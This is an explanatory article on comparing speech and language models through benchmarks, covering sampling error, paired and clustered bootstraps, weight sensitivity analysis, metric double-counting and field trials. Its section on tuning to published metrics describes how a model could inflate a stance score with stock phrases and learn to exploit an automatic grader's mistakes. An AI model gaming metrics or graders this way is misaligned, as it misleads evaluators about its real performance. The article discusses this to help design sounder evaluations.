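In the newest commercial systems, faster replies still come with more interruptions. *IndicFDB* (2026) ran tests like those of the original Full-Duplex-Bench in Indian languages. OpenAI's GPT Live replied after 0.07 to 0.28 seconds on average, depending on the language, but it stayed silent during only 24% to 74% of the speaker's pauses. Gemini 3.8 Live stayed silent during every pause in all ten languages and took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds to reply. A quiz player would still want GPT Live for its speed, while someone dictating a letter would want Gemini 3.8 Live so that they could pause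 without being interrupted.

A system can wait through pauses and still take its turns, but the systems that do this best are slower to answer. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime took over in 1% of synthetic pauses and at every real end of a turn, and it managed both by taking 1.47 seconds to reply. Chen and colleagues' own model replied after 0.44 seconds, but it took over in 17% of synthetic pauses and at 99.7% of the real ends of turns. Li and Chu go too far when they call the conflict between waiting through pauses and taking the turn inherent, though they have a reason to think so, since their own model talks over 83% of synthetic pauses.

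## Testing whether the choice holds

GPT-4o responded to 78% of the interruptions in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, and Freeze-Omni responded to 72%. That gap puts GPT-4o first for calls from a quiet room, but each figure comes from only 200 clips, and a different 200 could have reversed the order. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between samples. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is

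√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 0.043

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 0.06, so it runs from −0.02 to 0.14. Because the interval includes zero, these clips don't establish which of the two systems handles interruptions better.

### Comparing systems clip by clip

The two results probably aren't independent, because both systems heard the same clips and some clips are hard for any system. A paired comparison uses this. If both systems succeed on a clip, or both fail, the clip doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the clips that one system handles and the other doesn't can separate them. If *b* is the share that only the first system handles, *c* is the share that only the second handles, and *n* is the number of clips, then

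standard error = √([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*)

Here are two sets of results that would both produce the published 78% and 72%:

| | Only GPT-4o responds | Only Freeze-Omni responds | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fail on similar clips | 20 clips | 8 clips | 0.026 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| They fail on unrelated clips | 43 clips | 31 clips | 0.043 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

GPT-4o is probably better in the first case, but nobody can tell whether it is in the second. A reader needs the result for each clip to know which case applies. A developer would need about 300 clips in the first case and 800 in the second to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

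A system can also respond differently when given the same clip again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-problem coding test, where averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. It also notes that one error bar per model isn't enough for every comparison on a leaderboard, since the error depends on which two models the reader compares.

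### Clips that share a scenario

Suppose the 200 clips came from 40 written dialogues, each read in five voices. If a system's response depended only on the dialogue, the test would have only 40 independent observations. The standard error would be √5 times as large, or about 0.097 instead of 0.043.

Usually the truth lies between these extremes, and a bootstrap can estimate it from the data:

1. Draw 40 dialogues at random from the 40, allowing repeats.
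2. For each one drawn, take all five clips with both systems' results.
3. Recalculate the difference between the systems' weighted scores.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

Drawing single clips in the first step would treat all 200 as independent. Mishra and colleagues draw agents first and then scenarios, because each agent's ten scenarios share the same long instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions, with all their paraphrases, for the same reason.

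*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that this kind of correction can more than triple standard errors.

### Varying the weights

Adding more clips reduces sampling error, but it doesn't show how much an interruption matters. The simplest test of the weights is to change one at a time, rescale the others in proportion, and note where the winner changes. This test is easy to follow, but it misses cases where two weights are wrong at once.

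Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, proposed exploring all the plausible weights at once. Their method, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, produces three results for each option:

- The acceptability index is the share of plausible weight sets that put the option first.
- The central weights are the typical weights with which it wins.
- The confidence factor is how often it would still win with its central weights, given the errors in the measurements.

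For example, suppose a developer thinks interruptions deserve between 50% and 80% of the weight and splits the rest equally between backchannels, talking to others and background speech. With the 2024 and 2025 systems, Nova Sonic wins below 52%, Freeze-Omni from 52% to 75%, and GPT-4o above that. If every weight in the range is equally plausible, the acceptability indices are:

| System | Range of 50% to 80% | Range of 30% to 80% |
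|---|---|---|
| Nova Sonic | 7% | 44% |
| Freeze-Omni | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |

Freeze-Omni's central weight on interruptions is about 64% in both columns. With that weight, it leads GPT-4o by 0.028 with a standard error of about 0.03, so its confidence factor is roughly 82%.

The second column shows how much the result depends on the range of weights. A developer who widens the range to look cautious may only be adding weights that nobody would choose, so the range needs a justification, just as a single set of weights does.

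When all four weights can vary, a computer can draw thousands of random sets of weights. Dividing four random numbers by their total favours nearly equal weights. It's better to pick three random points between 0 and 1, use the lengths of the four pieces between them as the weights, and discard any set outside the plausible range. It also helps to record second places, because a system that comes second with almost any weights may be a safer choice than one that often comes first and sometimes last. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, which describes the method's use in weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, ranks options as best, second best and so on.

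### What benchmarks found when they changed their own weights

Three benchmarks from 2026 tested their own rankings in this way:

- Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, scored 13 models on nine metrics as they used software tools to answer financial questions. The overall score is a plain average.
- Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, gave nine models 100 tasks from investment banking, such as building a valuation spreadsheet. Each task has a list of criteria, weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10.
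- Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models give their own view when asked for it and report experts' views when asked for those.

All three measured the effect with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

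| Benchmark | Change to the weights | Lowest correlation | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinTrace | Drop each metric in turn, balance the groups of metrics, or use the median | 0.974 | 1 of 78 |
| BankerToolBench | Use three other scales of importance, or triple each category of criteria | 0.944 | 1 of 36 |
| Stance flexibility | Use other mixtures of the metrics | 0.857 | 2 of 28 |
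| Stance flexibility | Use one metric alone | 0.214 | 11 of 28 |

The first two correlations differ only because FinTrace has more models, since the worst result in each case was a single swap between neighbours. The correlation also treats a swap at the top like any other, although a developer choosing one system cares much more about the top. In BankerToolBench, the swap was between the third and fourth models, which scored 53.6% and 53.2% under the original weights. GPT-5.4 stayed first throughout.

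In Liu and Ren's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under every rule that combined the metrics, and Gemma-3-27B ranked above it only under two of the three single metrics. These results don't fully support their claim that the order of their top three is "an artefact of the weights".

However, every mixture Liu and Ren tried gave at least 20% of the weight to one metric, which measures how much an answer's meaning changes when the question asks for expert opinion. DeepSeek gets the maximum score on it. If that weight falls below about 17% and the other two metrics keep their original ratio, Gemma takes the lead. Liu and Ren suspect that the metric partly measures drift in topic, and suggest either recalculating it or reporting it separately. Removing it from the score would put DeepSeek third. They are right not to name a winner, because the ranking depends on this weight and the bootstrap intervals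 for the three models overlap.

### When weights decide the result

One explanation for these results is that weights matter little when metrics rise together but decide the result when metrics trade off. FinTrace mostly supports this. Its top model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores at least as well on every metric as eight of the other 12 models, so no weights could put those eight ahead of it.

But a trade-off alone isn't enough to change the ranking. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, makes so few tool calls that it gets perfect scores on both efficiency metrics. Opus scores 0.93 and almost 1.00 on them, so Qwen's lead is very small, and it is far behind Opus on all the other metrics. The two efficiency metrics would need about 93% of the weight for Qwen to overtake Opus.

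GPT-5.4 is a more serious rival to Opus. It scores 3.00 out of 5 for the factual correctness of its final answers, while Opus scores 2.65. GPT-5.4 would come first overall if correctness had more than about 48% of the weight and the other eight metrics shared the rest equally. Plenty of financial firms would give correctness half the weight, but none of Cao and colleagues' reweighted averages gave it more than a sixth. When they repeated the scoring with a different judge model, GPT-5.4's lead on correctness grew, and the weight on correctness needed to put it first fell below 30%.

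BankerToolBench has a similar gap. Lau and colleagues changed the weights on criteria within each task, but not the mix of tasks. On the 27 tasks on client and marketing materials, Opus scores 60.3 and GPT-5.4 scores 58.8. On the 37 financial-modelling tasks, Opus scores 49.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 57.5. A bank that wanted only these two kinds of work would do better with Opus if more than 85% of the work were client and marketing materials, assuming that Opus's 1.5-point lead there isn't chance.

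The mix of test questions can substantially change models' scores and rankings. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted questions to account for groups that models tend to get right or wrong together. Some scores changed by as much as 10%, and some models moved up to five places in a ranking of 14.

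*Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the problem as general. If every task ranks the systems in the same order, the overall ranking is stable, but the extra tasks add little information. Tasks that rank the systems differently reveal more about them, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on how the benchmark combines the results. A stable ranking is therefore not always a sign of a good benchmark for conversation, where applications have different requirements.

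### Counting one behaviour twice

Including two metrics that measure nearly the same thing gives that thing extra weight. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to how often a system stops for interruptions and how often it keeps talking through backchannels. Adding a third metric, how often the system answers the interruption, would make interruptions count for more than backchannels, because the third metric closely follows the first.

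| | Stops | Answers | Keeps talking | Average without "answers" | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 77 |

Adding the metric puts A ahead, because interruptions now have two thirds of the weight. The remedy is to set a weight for each behaviour first and then divide it among the metrics that measure it.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows how far a metric's stated weight can differ from its influence. In its example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total score is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three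 times as much as publications.

Differences in spread have a similar effect, because a metric on which all systems score about the same can't move the ranking much. In Liu and Ren's score, the change in meaning has 30% of the weight but a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the total, while the use of phrases such as "I think" has 20% of the weight and a correlation of 0.86. Paruolo and colleagues found mismatches in six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They also found that, because of correlations in the data, often no set of weights can give each metric its stated influence.

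Developers don't need to adjust weights until every metric has the influence they expected. The dean's weights still give the correct trade-off, in which one point of teaching makes up for one point of publications. A developer who sets weights by the harm each mistake does has no reason to change them because two metrics are correlated, provided the two harms are separate. For example, a wrong confirmation code and a long wait may often occur in the same system, but each one harms the caller separately.

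### Adding a system that reverses the ranking

On a local scale, where the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100, adding a poor system can change which of the others wins. This can happen, for example, when task completion has 60% of the weight and reply time has 40%.

| System | Tasks completed | Reply time | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.0 s | **60** | 60 |
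| B | 60% | 0.5 s | 40 | **88** |
| C | 20% | 0.6 s | – | 32 |

C is worse than B on both metrics, so nobody would choose it. But including it widens the completion scale from 10 points to 50, so A's ten-point lead now adds a fifth as much to its score. This reverses the ranking of A and B, although neither system has changed.

Global scales prevent this. If they run from 0% to 100% for completion and from five seconds to zero for reply time, A scores 74 and B scores 72 whether or not C is present. If the ends of a scale have to change, the developer should set the weights again.

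Liu and Ren's score depends on which models they tested, because they divide one metric by a ceiling taken from those models. Replacing their ceiling with the highest value in the group left the ranking unchanged, but a new model could still shift every score. They recommend a fixed ceiling for the next version.

### Choosing weights after seeing the results

A salesperson could use FinTrace's results to show GPT-5.4 winning by putting half the weight on correct answers, and a rival could show Opus winning by using equal weights. Both sets of weights sound reasonable, so a buyer couldn't tell from the weights alone that someone had picked them to suit the result. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for sentient AI, quotes Saltelli's warning that composites without rigorous sensitivity tests can be "constructed to tell any story".

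A sensitivity test can be selective, because its publisher chooses which weights and statistics to report. Moving weight to two of the index's less prominent categories still gave a rank correlation of 0.957 with the original, but ten jurisdictions changed tier. Reporting only the correlation would make the change look trivial.

Before anyone sees the results, the developer should write a plan that lists the metrics, scales, minimum requirements, plausible range of weights and smallest difference worth acting on. If two finalists differ by less than that, the developer can choose the cheaper one without claiming that it performed better. A developer who later discovers a harm that the plan left out can still change the weights, but should publish both rankings and explain the change.

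*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds the useful check of running the whole comparison on two samples from the same model. If the procedure finds a difference, it is too sensitive to chance.

### Tuning a system to the published metrics

Developers can also raise a score without improving the system. In Liu and Ren's benchmark, Gemini-3.1-Pro comes last with 0.399. If it always used phrases such as "I think" when asked for its own view, never used them when asked for experts' views, and otherwise answered the same way, its score would rise to 0.511, enough to pass the model above it. Liu and Ren gave this metric the smallest weight because it is easy to manipulate.

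Efficiency metrics have the opposite problem: a system's score can fall as the system improves. Cao and colleagues trained a small model to use financial tools, and its tool calls per question rose from about two to between five and seven. Its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.22 to 0.58 at best, while its step efficiency fell from 0.92 to about 0.86. A team with an efficiency target might have rejected the better model.

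Private test cases are the usual remedy. Lau and colleagues have kept many similar tasks private to check whether a model does much better on the public ones. A large gap would be strong evidence of tuning, but a small gap wouldn't rule it out, because training on some tasks can also raise scores on others like them. When Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of their tasks, its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. They found no sign of cheating in the transcripts, but the automatic grader wrongly passes 19% of the criteria that human graders fail, so a model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Evaluators therefore need to occasionally change both the tasks and the grading method, and have people check a sample.

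### Trying the finalists in the intended setting

Benchmarks are better at removing weak candidates than at choosing between close ones. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to compare pairs of outputs without knowing which model had produced them. Excluding ties, the bankers' overall preference agreed with the benchmark in 98% of comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, which are far apart in the ranking. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreement fell to 76%, and on formatting alone it was 52%, close to chance.

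A more basic reason to run a trial is that the same model can behave differently in different applications. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical assistants built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. They behave very differently, but a test of the model alone couldn't distinguish them. In the paper's notation, behaviour is *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the software and instructions around it, and *C* is the setting, including the users. Knowing *M* doesn't determine behaviour unless *S* and *C* are fixed.

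The surrounding software can affect models differently, so the ranking of two models can depend on the instructions they are given. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with three models, four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model to the top of the scale for that behavior but had no measurable effect on another.

The effect isn't always large. Lau and colleagues ran two models in three different agent programs, and the scores varied by only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. Cost varied much more. GPT-5.2 cost $2.32 per run in one program and $1.10 in another, and it scored slightly lower in the more expensive one. Benchmark results are still useful for making a shortlist, but a developer can't know in advance how well they will carry over to a particular product.

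The trial should use the product's own instructions, tools and microphones, and assign users to the finalists at random. The developer should choose the main outcome beforehand, such as the share of callers who get what they need without calling back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 80% to 85%, the trial needs about 900 callers for each system. If people call more than once, each person should stay with one system, and the bootstrap should resample people, not calls.

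A trial of this size can't replace the tests for minimum requirements. Even with no serious failures in 900 calls, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 300. A system should pass those tests with simulated users before real users depend on it.

If the trial and the weighted score favour different systems, the developer should check how often the relevant events occurred in the trial against the estimates used to set the weights. The kitchen assistant that ignores side conversations was the better choice only if the cook talked to someone else at least three times an hour, and a week of real use would show whether that is true. If the estimates were right, the score leaves out something that matters to users, and the developer should choose the system that did better in the trial.
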